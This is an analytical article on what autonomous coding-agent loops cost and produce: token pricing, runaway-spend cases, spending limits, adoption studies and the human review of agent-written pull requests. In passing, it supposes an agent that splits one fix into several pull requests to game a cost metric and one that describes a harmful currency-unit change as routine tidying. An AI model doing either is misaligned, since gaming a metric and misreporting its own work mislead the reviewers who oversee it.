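| Fable 5.2 | $2.32 | $0.43 | $10.33 | $123.96 |
| Opus 5.5 | $1.16 | $0.24 | $5.77 | $69.24 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | $0.58 | $0.12 | $2.88 | $34.62 |
| Haiku 5.5 | $0.03 | $0.01 | $0.17 | $2.09 |

Other vendors' prices fall in a similar range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens for shorter prompts, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Anthropic affiche son nouveau Claude Opus 5.5 à 4 dollars le million* (2026). Google had scheduled the price of its Gemini 4 Argon to rise on 1 December to $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as Opus 5.5, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026). People on a flat subscription don't pay these prices directly, but the tokens a loop uses still count against their allowance.

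The table assumes a new session for every run. Claude Code's `/loop` submits its prompt in a session that is already open, so each check adds to what the next one has to read. Suppose a session checks a pull request every six minutes for eight hours, and each check takes one turn and adds 2,000 tokens. After 80 checks it has read 7.9 million tokens, compared with 1.6 million for 80 new sessions. The five-minute cache also expires between checks. If the harness writes the whole context to the cache again at every check, the day costs $39.60, compared with $2.97 with a one-hour cache.

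An engineer at Kilo, which makes a coding agent, traced a day's bill of over $800 to this pattern. Kilo's *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day* describes a command called `/ship` that opened a pull request and then monitored the CI tests and review comments. Every status check added text to the context, and whenever an unreliable test failed, the monitoring restarted with more text to read. The most expensive session cost $182.99 over 496 requests, with a peak context of 1.3 million tokens.

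The average request in that session cost 37 cents, almost the same as in a session with 283 requests, so the number of checks mattered at least as much as the growing context, which the engineer blames. The command had no limit on how long it could wait.

### Agents that start agents

Each sub-agent has its own context window and sends its own requests, according to Anthropic's documentation. If a coordinator and its four sub-agents each take 10 turns, they therefore read 1.45 million tokens in total, compared with 290,000 for a single agent.

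Retries multiply that figure again. Suppose the shop has fourteen failed tests, allows three attempts at each and uses five agents per attempt. The worst case is 14 × 3 × 5 = 210 runs, which use 61 million input tokens and cost about $50 in input with caching. If every sub-agent could start four more of its own, there would be 21 agents per attempt, and the morning's cost would rise to about $212. Even small limits can multiply to a large total, so the team should calculate it before turning the loop on.

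Sub-agents can also save tokens. Suppose an agent has to read a 30,000-token log with 40 turns still to go. If the log stays in its context, the agent reads it 40 times, for a total of 1.2 million tokens. A sub-agent that starts with 20,000 tokens, spends five turns on the log and returns a short summary reads about 220,000. Caching shrinks this advantage too, with the sub-agent costing $0.28 and keeping the log in context costing $0.38.

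The best-known estimate of the total is much higher. Pilarinos (2026) repeats Anthropic's older figure in *The Auto-Loop Tax*, that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat. But a chat is a very low baseline for a coding task, and Geng and Neubig found much smaller multiples when they compared their teams with a single agent.

### What tidier code saves

The state of the code also affects the cost, because an agent has to read the code before it can change it. Edwards-Alexander (2026) measured this in *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring*, using an application of about 150,000 lines that agents had written for him at the consultancy Thoughtworks. All the code for reading and writing data had ended up in one file of 17,155 lines.

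Edwards-Alexander had Claude plan a series of refactorings of that file. Before the first refactoring and after each one, a new sub-agent made the same small change to the application and reported how much it had read. Its change was then discarded. No agent could learn from the previous attempt, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

The input tokens needed for the change fell 83%, from 159,564 at the start to 27,360 at the end, though the amount of code hardly changed. Removing duplication in the first six steps did not measurably reduce token use. Most of the reduction came when Claude split the file into smaller ones, which let the agent open only the part it needed. Edwards-Alexander doubts that splitting the file at random would have worked, because the agent would then have had to search through many files.

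At Edwards-Alexander's assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the refactoring saved 40 cents per change. It used at most five million tokens, so it would pay for itself within 38 such changes. A loop that changes the file every hour would reach that point in less than two days, while a developer who rarely touches the file would take a long time.

Edwards-Alexander estimated these figures by dividing the number of characters the sub-agent reported reading by four. They count each file once, but the agent would have sent it to the model again at every later turn, so the real saving was probably larger. The time per change, however, rose from 342 to 454 seconds, perhaps because a bloated build cache slowed the tests.

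The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much token use varies by chance. During the first six refactoring steps, the file stayed at about 16,500 lines, yet the same change took 154,000 to 171,000 input tokens and about 9 to 23 minutes. A team that tries a cheaper prompt or model on one task could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new prompt or model.

Removing old text from the agent's context can also lower costs. Unblocked, which sells software for this purpose, cites a study in which reducing an agent's accumulated input and retries lowered its cost by 29% to 44%.

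### When the spending runs away

In the published cases of runaway spending, one missing or broken limit was usually enough.

On 9 May 2026, the developers at Mumega were supervising worker agents with this rule: when a worker reports progress, acknowledge it and assign the next step. The rule had no stop condition, and the agents used about 1.19 billion tokens in six hours, according to Mumega's *What 1.191B Tokens Taught Us About Agent Supervision* (2026). The cost of that many tokens depends heavily on how many come from the cache. At Opus 5.5's current prices, they would cost about $240 if almost all did and nearly $4,800 if none did.

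The developer nerudek lost about 400 million input tokens in 15 hours because a system of linked agents had no check for duplicates. The system made 5,080 requests, averaging nearly 79,000 tokens each, and everything looked normal from the outside. A cap on requests per hour would have caught this without anyone foreseeing the bug.

Other agents repeat themselves. In the Cursor forum thread *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a user describes an agent that used over 100 million tokens in an endless search before the user stopped it by hand. Cursor's support refused to credit the user for the wasted tokens. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, another user reported that an agent had read the same lines dozens or hundreds of times. Both agents needed a limit on repeated actions.

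In June 2026, a fault in Claude Code made the software ignore a setting that should have stopped sub-agents from starting further sub-agents. According to a bug report summarised in *The Slot Machine That Codes* (2026), a critical essay from the software consultancy NineTwoThree, the chain grew fifty levels deep. One session used four million tokens, the user's whole five-hour allowance, in under five minutes. Apart from that allowance, there was no working cap on the depth of the chain or the number of agents. If each agent starts two others, the tenth level below the first agent has 1,024 agents.

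A person can direct an agent and still not notice how much it is spending. Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he saw that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost him $1,000. He had been directing the agent from his phone, so this was not an unattended loop. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins's prepaid balance refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out. Without the automatic refill, the balance would have capped his spending. Many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach a limit, but Jenkins had no limit.

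The largest case is an Amazon job that used Claude to match author records with product listings. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the job cost $1.8 million, ran 860% over budget for five months before anyone noticed, and failed. "It's difficult to figure out how much anything [AI related] costs," a senior employee told the newspaper, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Contends With Unplanned Overspending on AI*.

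The percentages imply a budget of just under $190,000. If the spending was even, an alert at 100% of the budget would have gone off after little more than two weeks. The job may have been a batch of requests rather than a loop, but a loop needs the same alert. Shopifreaks' *Amazon burned $1.8M on a Claude project that ran 860% over budget* (2026) also lists two smaller overruns of $541,000 and $134,000, and reports that Amazon called the examples cherry-picked.

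### Limits, and what each one costs

A hard budget protects against every kind of runaway, even unforeseen ones, but only if the software checks it often enough. The shop's pseudocode checks the budget before starting each agent, so it can't stop an agent that is already running. A single run of 400 turns would cost about $37 in input with caching and $670 without. When several agents start at once, they can also all pass the check before the software has recorded any of their spending.

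The developer behind kau.sh has proposed, but not yet built, a gate that checks the day's spending against a ceiling before starting an expensive agent and blocks any task that would push spending over it. This requires a maximum cost for each task, which a turn limit provides. With a limit of 50 turns, the shop can reserve $1.76 for each agent and release whatever the agent doesn't use.

Both limits waste some work. An agent may be stopped one turn short of the solution, after the team has paid for fifty turns. Good notes in the state file let the next run recover part of that work. A daily ceiling can also block an urgent task in the afternoon because less important ones used up the money in the morning. The Claude Code fault is a reason to set a further limit on the provider's side, where a bug in the harness can't switch it off.

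The easiest way to save money is to run the loop less often. Going from every five minutes to every hour cuts the number of runs by a factor of twelve, but a failed test waits half an hour on average before an agent sees it, instead of two and a half minutes. Anthropic's Claude Code team recommends matching the interval to how often the thing being watched changes, and Macedo makes the same point about loops that run too often. For the shop, whose overnight failures can wait until 07:00, one run a day is enough.

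An event trigger avoids both the wait and the empty checks, but it also removes the limit that a schedule sets on runs per day. Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, found that his start-up's cloud agents pushed unfinished pull requests about ten times as often as sessions with a person did. Each push set off more tests and more model-based checks. An event-triggered loop therefore needs a cap on runs per hour.

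Scripts can do much of the monitoring without a model. In the kau.sh design, a lightweight process wakes often and runs simple checks, such as whether there is new work, and most of them only look at a file. If 10 of the 288 checks in a day find something and each starts a 10-turn run on Opus 5.5, the day's input costs $2.40, compared with $69.24 if every check started one. But a script handles only the cases its author expected. If the test system changes the format of its reports, an agent can probably still interpret them, while the script may break or find nothing.

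Using a cheaper model can reduce the cost of a loop. A 10-turn run on Haiku 5.5 costs about 3% as much as one on Opus 5.5, though the saving shrinks if Haiku needs more turns. Mendral, which sells an agent that investigates CI failures, divides the work among three tiers of model. It reviews the division regularly because tasks that needed Sonnet six months earlier sometimes run fine on Haiku.

It is hard to know in advance which tasks are easy. Pike compares it to choosing tasks for a junior developer, where an "easy" one turns out to be very hard. A small model may give up early on such a task, which costs little, or it may run for a long time and confidently produce a wrong change. Cheap models can also be slow. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who built his own system of agents, found that a model on his own computer took four to six minutes per task, compared with about 39 seconds in the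 cloud. The delay matters much more when a developer is waiting than when a loop runs at 07:00.

Pike's start-up needed several of these controls. When he added up the bills, it was spending $10,000 a week on coding agents, enough by his estimate to hire a pretty good engineer. Within a couple of days, he and his co-founder cut the spending substantially and kept most of the speed. One trivial saving was to stop the agents from running tests in a mode that printed every detail, since they only needed to read "success".

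Anthropic also gives a 50% discount on requests that can wait, which it processes in batches. This suits a large set of independent questions, like Amazon's author records. It suits an agent poorly because each turn depends on the result of the last, so the agent would have to wait for a batch every time. The Claude Code team advises running a small part of any large job first to see how much it uses.

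### Cost per accepted change

A team can lower its bill with all of these controls and still get poor value. One manager of about 100 engineers, quoted in *Can you know if coding agents are worth the cost?*, was spending five figures a month on coding agents and thought, without being sure, that they made the team more productive. A better measure than the bill is

cost per accepted change = total spending / number of changes that pass the check and are kept

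The total has to include failed attempts and the cost of checking. Tests can cost more than tokens. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes spending about $180 on 168 CI runs in one night, largely because of unreliable tests. He estimates that the agents wasted 1.7 to 2.5 million tokens on the same problem, which would cost no more than $10 as input to Opus 5.5.

Suppose the shop's loop runs for 20 mornings and makes 160 attempts, each with 50 turns on Opus 5.5. A second model checks each attempt in 10 turns, and each attempt needs one CI run, at Meiklejohn's average cost of $1.07.

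| Item | Number | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning scans | 20 | $0.34 | $6.80 |
| Attempts | 160 | $1.76 | $281.60 |
| Checks by a second model | 160 | $0.34 | $54.40 |
| CI runs | 160 | $1.07 | $171.20 |
| All spending | | | $514.00 |

The loop opens 80 pull requests, and the team merges and keeps 60 of them. The cost per accepted change is $514 / 60 = $8.57. Dividing by the number of attempts would make the loop look much cheaper, at $3.21. If the team later has to undo five of the changes, the cost per accepted change rises to $9.35.

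The measure is most useful for comparing two versions of a loop. Moving the attempts to Sonnet 5.5 would halve their price to $0.88 and lower the total to $373.20. But if the team keeps only 40 changes from the same number of attempts, each kept change costs $9.33, which is more than before. The switch lowers the cost per kept change only if the team keeps at least 44.

Like any target, the measure is easy to game. An agent that splits one fix into three pull requests cuts its cost per change by about two thirds without getting more done. The calculation also leaves out Dana's review time. If she spends 15 minutes on each of the 80 pull requests, at $80 an hour, her reviews add $1,600 to the $514. Each accepted change then costs about $35, and three quarters of that is for her time.

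## What loops have produced and what companies have paid

Dana's shop and its $35 per accepted change are fictional. Few real companies publish enough data to calculate that figure for their loops, but researchers have counted loops in open-source projects, and several companies have described what their loops produce. Much more is known about what companies spend on AI coding in general, with or without loops.

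### How many open-source projects run loops

In August 2026 Lulla and colleagues searched GitHub for loops. They started with 36,710 active repositories in ten programming languages and had 36,487 left after removing duplicates and projects that had gone offline.

A script looked for files that start one of eight coding agents on a schedule or in response to an event, and skipped workflows that need a person to start every run. It also checked the edit histories of some projects' notes for regular updates by agents. These searches found 256 candidate projects. One Claude model judged whether each project had run a loop, and a second tried to refute its answers. One of the researchers then checked the records of past runs and changed the models' answer in 60 cases.

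He confirmed loops in 217 projects, or 0.59% of the sample. Of these, 180 respond to events, mostly by reviewing new pull requests, while 21 run on a schedule and 15 do both. The remaining project's loop ran until its workflow broke. Claude Code is the main agent in 189 of the 217 projects. The maintainers of 12 projects had switched their loops off by the time of the search.

GitHub can mark a run as successful even if the agent never started, so the researcher had to check the run records. The xpk project had logged 6,290 runs of a workflow that uses Google's Gemini to sort issues. In every run the researcher checked, the workflow had ended before it reached the agent.

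Many of these loops lack the parts that practitioners recommend. Claude noted a spending or turn limit in 101 of the 256 candidates, a checker in 76 and a stop condition in 55. Only 35 carried anything over from one run to the next. That is less of a concern, because an agent that reviews one pull request may not need to know about the last one.

The true number of loops is probably higher. The script searched only the main branch of each public repository, so it could not detect a developer running `/loop` in a terminal. GitHub also lets people turn on automatic reviews by its Copilot agent for their own accounts. The researchers saw signs of this in 95 of the 159 projects where they measured the timing of reviews, but did not count it as the project's own loop. They did not sample projects where the search found nothing, so they can't estimate how many loops it missed.

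The study did not cover private company code. One developer quoted by Lulla and colleagues argued that loops last only where someone is already paid to review their output. If so, companies should have many more loops than volunteer projects do.

### What companies report

The little that companies have disclosed supports this. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, has a background coding agent called Inspect. Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, said in Anthropic's *Office Hours* interview with Boris Cherny that automations now start more Inspect sessions than people do. Some of these automations run at set times, and others run when an outside system sends a signal. Another agent at Ramp investigates every incident that reaches an engineer and posts its diagnosis in Slack.

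Background agents at Uber write one in nine pull requests without any human authoring, according to a talk by an Uber speaker that DX published. The speaker added, "This isn't a success story necessarily." *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) attributes more than 70% of Uber's pull requests to agents, but that includes agents that engineers prompt themselves, so one in nine is the better guide to loops. In April, Uber's own agent was writing about 1,800 code changes a week, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber's AI coding push is blowing past budgets as usage surges* (2026).

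Steve Kaliski, an engineer at Stripe, said on a podcast that the company's "Minions" produce about 1,300 pull requests a week. According to Osmani, Mozilla used a loop to fix 423 security problems in its Firefox browser within a month. Lulla and colleagues describe both numbers as self-reported and know of no study or dataset that supports them. Stripe's number counts proposed changes, so it doesn't show how many the company merged and kept.

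PostHog, which sells software for analysing how people use a product, has published a timeline of one case. At 11:28 on 28 August, an agent working for a customer sent a complaint that PostHog's tools had no command for creating a certain kind of record. About five minutes later, a monitoring agent had checked for duplicates and written a report. Eight minutes after that, another agent had opened a pull request.

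The first version wasn't good enough. Other agents reviewed it over several rounds, and the final version added tests and changes to the server. Andy Maguire, the engineer in charge, approved it at 14:22 and merged it at 17:27, and customers had the new command by 18:56. His only work was reviewing and a bit of prompting. The monitoring agent also checks later that a fix still works.

PostHog chose its own example and sells the system Maguire described. Ramp's account appears on a page that Anthropic uses to attract customers. Neither PostHog nor Ramp published how many of its loops' changes it rejected, so readers can't tell whether these days were typical or unusually good.

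### Where loops do well and badly

Ronacher dislikes much of the code that loops write, but he still uses them. He finds that they work astonishingly well for porting, or translating a program into another programming language, and he used one to port his library MiniJinja to Go. He also recommends them for searching for faster code, scanning for security flaws and researching a problem.

These jobs suit a loop partly because they are easy to check. Developers can compare a rewritten program with the old version, or time a program to see whether a change made it faster. Ronacher gives more weight to the fact that most of his examples either transform existing code or produce something temporary, such as a prototype or a list of findings. He thinks a loop can rely on another model to judge its work in these cases. That fits the evidence that model judges often accept wrong work, because mistakes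 in a prototype do little harm if someone is going to throw it away.

In an interview with Ramp, Cherny said Claude had cut the median time of one set of Anthropic's automated tests from about 18 minutes to 6. After merging each improvement, Claude scheduled itself to return a day later, when it could measure the effect in real use, and then looked for the next one. It continued for days, then showed him a chart. Few engineers would have the patience for that. Cherny gave the figures from memory and was talking about his own product.

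Ronacher has had little success with loops on code that has to last and that he cares about, partly because defensive patches pile up from run to run. In June 2026 he judged the code from hands-off tools worse than what he had been getting the previous autumn, when a person steered the agent more often. Many programmers would accept code that he rejects. PostHog's new command also has to last, but it was a small addition to a system that already had most of the functionality it needed, and it still took several rounds of review.

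Some teams may have to use loops whatever they think of the code loops produce. Attackers and security researchers can run agents against a project continuously. Ronacher points to the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who are overwhelmed by security reports that are now mostly AI-generated. He expects maintainers to need their own loops to sort through such reports, even if people continue to write the fixes.

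### What larger samples show

Several companies that sell analytics to engineering managers have compared developers who use AI a lot with those who use it less. Jellyfish followed 7,548 engineers in the first quarter of 2026. AI Productivity reports that the engineers with the largest token budgets produced about twice as many pull requests as colleagues with smaller budgets, at ten times the token cost.

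The extra pull requests are even more expensive than that ratio suggests. If an engineer spends $100 a month on tokens and produces ten pull requests, a heavy user on Jellyfish's ratios spends $1,000 and produces twenty. The second ten cost $90 each, compared with $10 for the first ten. That can still be a bargain if each one saves half a day of work that somebody needed done.

Other data suggest that developers soon rewrite much of this code. Faros AI reported in March 2026 that churn, the share of code changed or deleted shortly after it was written, rose 861%, or nearly tenfold, under high AI adoption. According to AI Directory, GitClear found 9.4 times as much churn among regular AI users as among non-users. Alex Circei, who runs the analytics company Waydev, says managers see developers accept 80% to 90% of AI-written code at first, but after a few weeks of revisions only 10% to 30%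 of it is still there and working.

These numbers show a change, but not how much AI is to blame for it. Engineers with large token budgets may have been more productive to begin with, or may work on newer projects where everyone rewrites more. A tenfold rise is also hard to judge without knowing the starting level. All four companies sell ways to measure the problem they describe.

Older figures show how a company can produce more code without delivering software faster. Dubach cites June 2025 data from Faros on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91% and the standard measures of a company's software delivery stayed flat. Dubach also cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code is only 25% to 35% of software development. If the share is 30%, doing that part twice as fast shortens the whole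 process by 15%.

Ronacher's complaint about quality has some support. In a December 2025 article quoted in Slashdot's *Does AI Really Make Coders Faster?*, Tariq Shaukat said that newer models produce fewer obvious bugs but more "code smells", subtler flaws that make a program hard to maintain. Shaukat runs Sonar, which sells tools for finding such flaws. *SpecBench* provides stronger evidence, because its hidden tests revealed cases where agents in outer loops had built features that worked separately but failed together.

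A randomised trial is the best way to separate the effect of a tool from differences between the people who choose to use it and those who don't. One such trial, cited by Lulla and colleagues, found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time they save.

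### An experiment without results

Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment of their own. Agents will try to fix real issues from a benchmark such as SWE-bench under eight conditions, which combine three choices:

- The agent either gets an explicit goal through a command such as `/goal`, or only the text of the issue.
- It either gets warnings from static analysis, which looks for flaws in code without running it, or works without them. If it also has a goal, the goal includes fixing any new warnings.
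- When it asks a question, either a rule approves whatever it proposes or a model answers in the way a developer would.

The model, the harness and the limits on time and tokens will stay the same throughout. An attempt succeeds only if the final code passes both the benchmark's own tests, which are withheld from the agent, and the tests that passed before. The researchers will also record new warnings, tokens, running time and memory use.

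The simulated developer is the riskiest part. The researchers plan to record how real developers answer agents' questions, build the simulation from those records and test it on other sessions. If its answers match the developers' answers too rarely, they will drop it.

*Loop Engineering* reports no results yet, because the researchers plan to run the experiment for a later journal article. The experiment will test single runs, so it can show whether a goal or extra feedback improves one attempt, but not whether a loop that runs every night improves a project over several months. It will also have no group of developers working without agents. Lulla and colleagues suggest that later studies follow successive runs and look for reviews of unchanged code, or for changes that one run makes and another reverses.

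### What companies pay

Companies report their spending on AI coding more readily than its results. Their bills combine the cost of running loops with the cost of prompts typed by developers, and often include AI uses unrelated to code.

Uber is the best-documented case. In April 2026 its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Uber had used up its annual AI budget in a few months, after encouraging staff to use tools such as Claude Code and ranking engineers by how much they used them. In *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, Willison (2026) found this unsurprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could predict how popular coding agents would become.

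By June, Uber had capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month on each agentic coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Some later reports left out that the limit applied to each tool separately, which meant someone who used both Cursor and Claude Code could spend $3,000. The limit is generous for a person typing prompts, but a loop that starts a ten-turn run on Opus 5.5 every five minutes would use up $1,500 in about 22 days at current prices, even with caching and without counting the model's output.

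In August Uber presented its spending as under control. Medisetty reports that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4 times between February and August, while total spending had been fairly stable since April. The spending comparison starts two months later than the request comparison, and April was the month when the overrun became public, so spending stabilised at a high level. With the model held constant, the cost of 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak. Medisetty gives no totals in dollars.

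Uber has reduced the amount of text it sends to the models in several ways. With more than 100 tools installed, the tools' descriptions alone added 50,000 to 70,000 tokens to every request, so agents now look up a tool when they need it. They can also put several steps into one script, which keeps the intermediate results out of the context window. In one test, an agent that fetched 50 rows from a very wide database table used 1.4 million tokens without a script and 900 with one. Uber also gives sub-agents a cheaper model by default, and Medisetty calls that setting "the most impactful lever" among the company's model defaults.

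Medisetty writes that Uber uses spending tiers "to avoid imposing strict caps". Engineers get alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve a higher tier. Naga likewise denied that restricting access had lowered costs, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*. Neither explains what happened to the $1,500 limit. The tiers may have replaced it, or they may be the same system described in softer terms.

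Uber's problem is unusual, according to Ramp's payment data. The often-repeated figure of about $7,500 per employee a month comes from Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* and describes the 1% of firms that spend the most on AI. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* gives the figures for July, and Ramp (2026) gives those for August and September.

| AI spending per employee per month | Median firm | Top 10% of firms | Top 1% of firms |
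|---|---|---|---|
| Published in June | $11.38 | $611 | $7,449 |
| July | $11.95 | about $650 | $7,400 |
| August | $14.74 | $740 | $8,568 |
| September | $15.70 | $813 | $9,568 |

In June, Ramp pointed out that even the top 1% of companies spent less than half an engineer's salary on AI. The Next Web puts that salary at roughly $16,000 a month. By that figure, the share had reached about 60% by September. But Ramp counts any payment for AI models, subscriptions or tokens, so a small company whose product runs on a language model could rank near the top without using coding agents. The sample also includes only Ramp customers that pay for AI.

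Bryan Catanzaro of the chipmaker Nvidia told Axios in April that his team spent far more on computing than on its staff. Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee*, and others have used the remark as evidence that AI costs more than the people it might replace. But Catanzaro runs applied deep learning, where training and testing models takes enormous amounts of computing whether people or agents write the code, and he did not say how much of the cost came from coding agents. Jellyfish's *The State of AI* (2026) has a better example from March 2026, the first user it recorded whose tokens cost more in a month than a junior developer earns.

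### From flat prices to meters

Part of the shock came from a change in pricing. A guest on WBUR (2026) explained that a company used to pay perhaps $20 or $25 a month for each engineer, and extra only for use beyond a limit. That works for a vendor when customers type their own prompts, because they stop to sleep and go to meetings, but a loop can use up an allowance overnight.

Vendors responded by changing their pricing within a few months of each other. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic moved from a flat fee to charging by use. According to LeadDev, GitHub Copilot began using credits tied to tokens, with higher rates for large models and long agent sessions, and OpenAI began charging business customers for Codex by the token. Cursor and Windsurf raised the prices of their Pro plans and introduced monthly credits or quotas. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that he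 expected people to buy intelligence "on a meter", like electricity or water.

Metered billing changes which loops are worth running, because a check that finds nothing costs money every time, whereas it is effectively free on a flat plan with allowance to spare.

Falling token prices have not brought bills down. Bain found that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number companies used grew by 450%. Spending therefore rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. According to Ramp, OpenAI's and Anthropic's average price per token in the week ending 23 October 2026 was 27% lower than a month earlier, but companies spent 8.9% more on tokens.

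### Who gains from heavy use

In the first half of 2026, some large companies treated high token use as a goal in itself, a practice called "tokenmaxxing". According to *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026), Amazon ranked employees by the tokens they used, and Meta considered AI use in performance reviews. Gergely Orosz reports in *Software Engineering + AI* (Orosz and swyx, 2026) that Salesforce employees can look up how much their colleagues spend. As a result, people use tokens to look productive, and a loop makes this easy even when they are away from their desks.

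By the summer Amazon and Meta had dropped their rankings. Even Scott Wu, whose company Cognition makes a coding agent, said on a podcast that people had got "carried away" and should rank engineers by output instead (Fortune, 2026).

There is good reason to suspect that loops benefit AI companies more than their customers. Anthropic received 60.5% of the token spending that Ramp tracked in late October, and its employees are among the most prominent advocates of loops. Pike points to an OpenAI article that describes the cost of an agent's failed attempt as "near zero". He replies that this is true if your tokens are free, and that staff at AI companies are shielded from bills that everyone else has to pay. A developer at OpenAI can therefore sincerely recommend a way of working that a small start-up could not afford.

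In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said on a podcast that he could not yet connect the company's AI statistics to useful features for customers. He said the costs were "harder to justify" without that link, The Information reported.

People who defend the spending often point to work that nobody would otherwise have done. At Ramp, Claude made progress on removing circular dependencies from a large code base. One of PostHog's loops checks the team's Slack channel for bugs that are annoying enough to mention but too small to put on a to-do list. Cherny has a loop that deletes unused code every day.

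This kind of work is hard to value. A team may have neglected it because engineers were too expensive, in which case cheaper labour makes it worthwhile, or because it didn't matter much. Security fixes clearly belong in the first group. Deleting unused code could belong in either, depending on how often people have to read the files around it.

Sengottuvelu argues that a company shouldn't try to minimise its costs as long as every dollar it spends on tokens earns more than a dollar. That is correct, but the company has to know what the last dollar earned, and Jellyfish's figures suggest that the last one earns much less than the first. Ramp controls the cost of its loops more tightly than its engineers' spending. It uses cheaper models for automations that no person is directing, but it doesn't set token budgets for engineers. Colleagues get in touch with anyone whose spending suddenly jumps.

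Cost per merged pull request, which is close to cost per accepted change, would help to settle such arguments. An article on *MIT Technology Review*'s website recommended it in November, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026) notes that the computer company HPE produced the article, not the magazine's editors. The article also recommends running routine work on a company's own computers, and cites HPE's savings of 30% to 50% as an example. That advice deserves the same caution as an advertisement. The measure is still sensible, and Uber tracks it for its automated agents, along with the share of changes it later has to undo, but hasn't published the results.

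### Why the same loop pays for one team and not another

Over 20 mornings, the shop's loop and Dana's reviews cost $2,114 and produced 80 pull requests. If each change the team keeps saves a developer one hour, worth $80, the loop pays for itself when the team keeps at least 27 changes. The shop keeps 60. Another team could run the same loop on code with poor tests, keep 15 changes and lose over $900. That team would lose money even if tokens were free, because it would need to keep 23 changes to cover reviews and test runs.

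If only 10% to 30% of changes lasted, as in Waydev's figures, the shop would keep between 8 and 24 and would also lose money. The comparison is rough because Waydev measures code, not pull requests, but it shows why a team should count again a month after merging.

An agent's results also depend on what it can find out about the company. Uber built a searchable map of its code, data, teams and past incidents, with 24 million entries. In Medisetty's example, an agent with access to the map found the right data table in 38 seconds. The same model without it searched for 20 minutes, started two sub-agents and wrongly concluded that no one could query the data. Uber picked the example, but new employees at large companies often have the same problem. A small team may not need such a map, because the agent can read most of its code directly. A medium-sized team may have too much code for an agent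 to read and too few engineers to build the map.

Large companies also gain more from finding cheaper models. Uber tests models on thousands of its own past pull requests and switches when a cheaper one works well enough. The testing makes sense when engineers and loops together run tens of thousands of agent tasks a day, but it could cost more than it saves for a loop that runs once each morning.

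Chance makes the comparison harder still. One run can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task, according to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, which analysed eight leading models on a standard set of bug-fixing tasks. A company with thousands of runs a day will see a fairly steady average, but a team with eight runs each morning can have a cheap week followed by an expensive one even if the loop hasn't changed.

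## Human review of what loops produce

The shop's loop opens about four pull requests a morning, and Dana reads them in an hour. Suppose the team adds loops that upgrade libraries, delete unused code and fill gaps in the documentation, until 40 new pull requests are waiting every morning. That number is plausible for a busy project, since Osmani says his open-source project was until recently getting up to 80 or 90 a day. At 15 minutes each, 40 pull requests take ten hours to read. Dana has four hours a day for review, which is enough time to read 16.

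The other 24 go into a backlog, which grows to 480 pull requests after 20 working days. A change that joins the end of the queue then waits another 30 working days. By then the code around it has changed, so an agent may have to redo it. If Dana instead reviews every change the day it arrives, she has six minutes for each and has to skim. Developers quoted by Lulla and colleagues expect this second outcome, with tired reviewers becoming a "rubber stamp".

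### Making the queue fit the reader

Dana needs some slack even if the loops stay within her limit. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, changes arrive at random and take varying lengths of time to review. If μ is the average number she can review in a day and λ is the average number that arrive, then

average time from arrival to decision = 1 / (μ − λ) days

With μ = 16, that comes to a quarter of a day when an average of 12 changes arrive daily, one day at 15 and five days at 15.8. At 16 or more, the backlog grows without limit. The model fits loops that deliver one batch a night only loosely, but they also need spare review capacity for days when Dana is ill or a single change takes an hour.

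The table compares ways of handling 40 changes a night. The last two rows are based on the assumption that a reviewer spends 3 of the 15 minutes opening the change and reading the issue, and the other 12 on the code.

| Approach | Reading per day | Changes nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 10 hours | 0 |
| Read a random quarter | 2.5 hours | 30 |
| Read the 8 riskiest and one in eight of the rest | 3 hours | 28 |
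| Read everything, with half as much code per change | 6 hours | 0 |
| Sort by risk and halve the code | 1.8 hours | 28 |

Reading a random quarter of the changes catches at most a quarter of the bad ones on average, so sampling alone is a poor way to keep them out. Sorting changes by risk lets Dana focus on those where a mistake would do the most harm, such as changes to payments, logins and customer data.

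Practitioners disagree about how review rules affect waiting times. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory of how agents change review. The theory predicts shorter waits if people sign off only on the changes that matter, and longer waits if they sign off on everything. It is based on opinions, some of them from vendors, and nobody has tested it yet.

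Sorting fails when a dangerous change looks routine. The agent that switched `order_total` from euros to cents could honestly have described its work as tidying up. Sorting changes by a fixed rule, based on which files and functions they affect, is safer than relying on the agent's own description.

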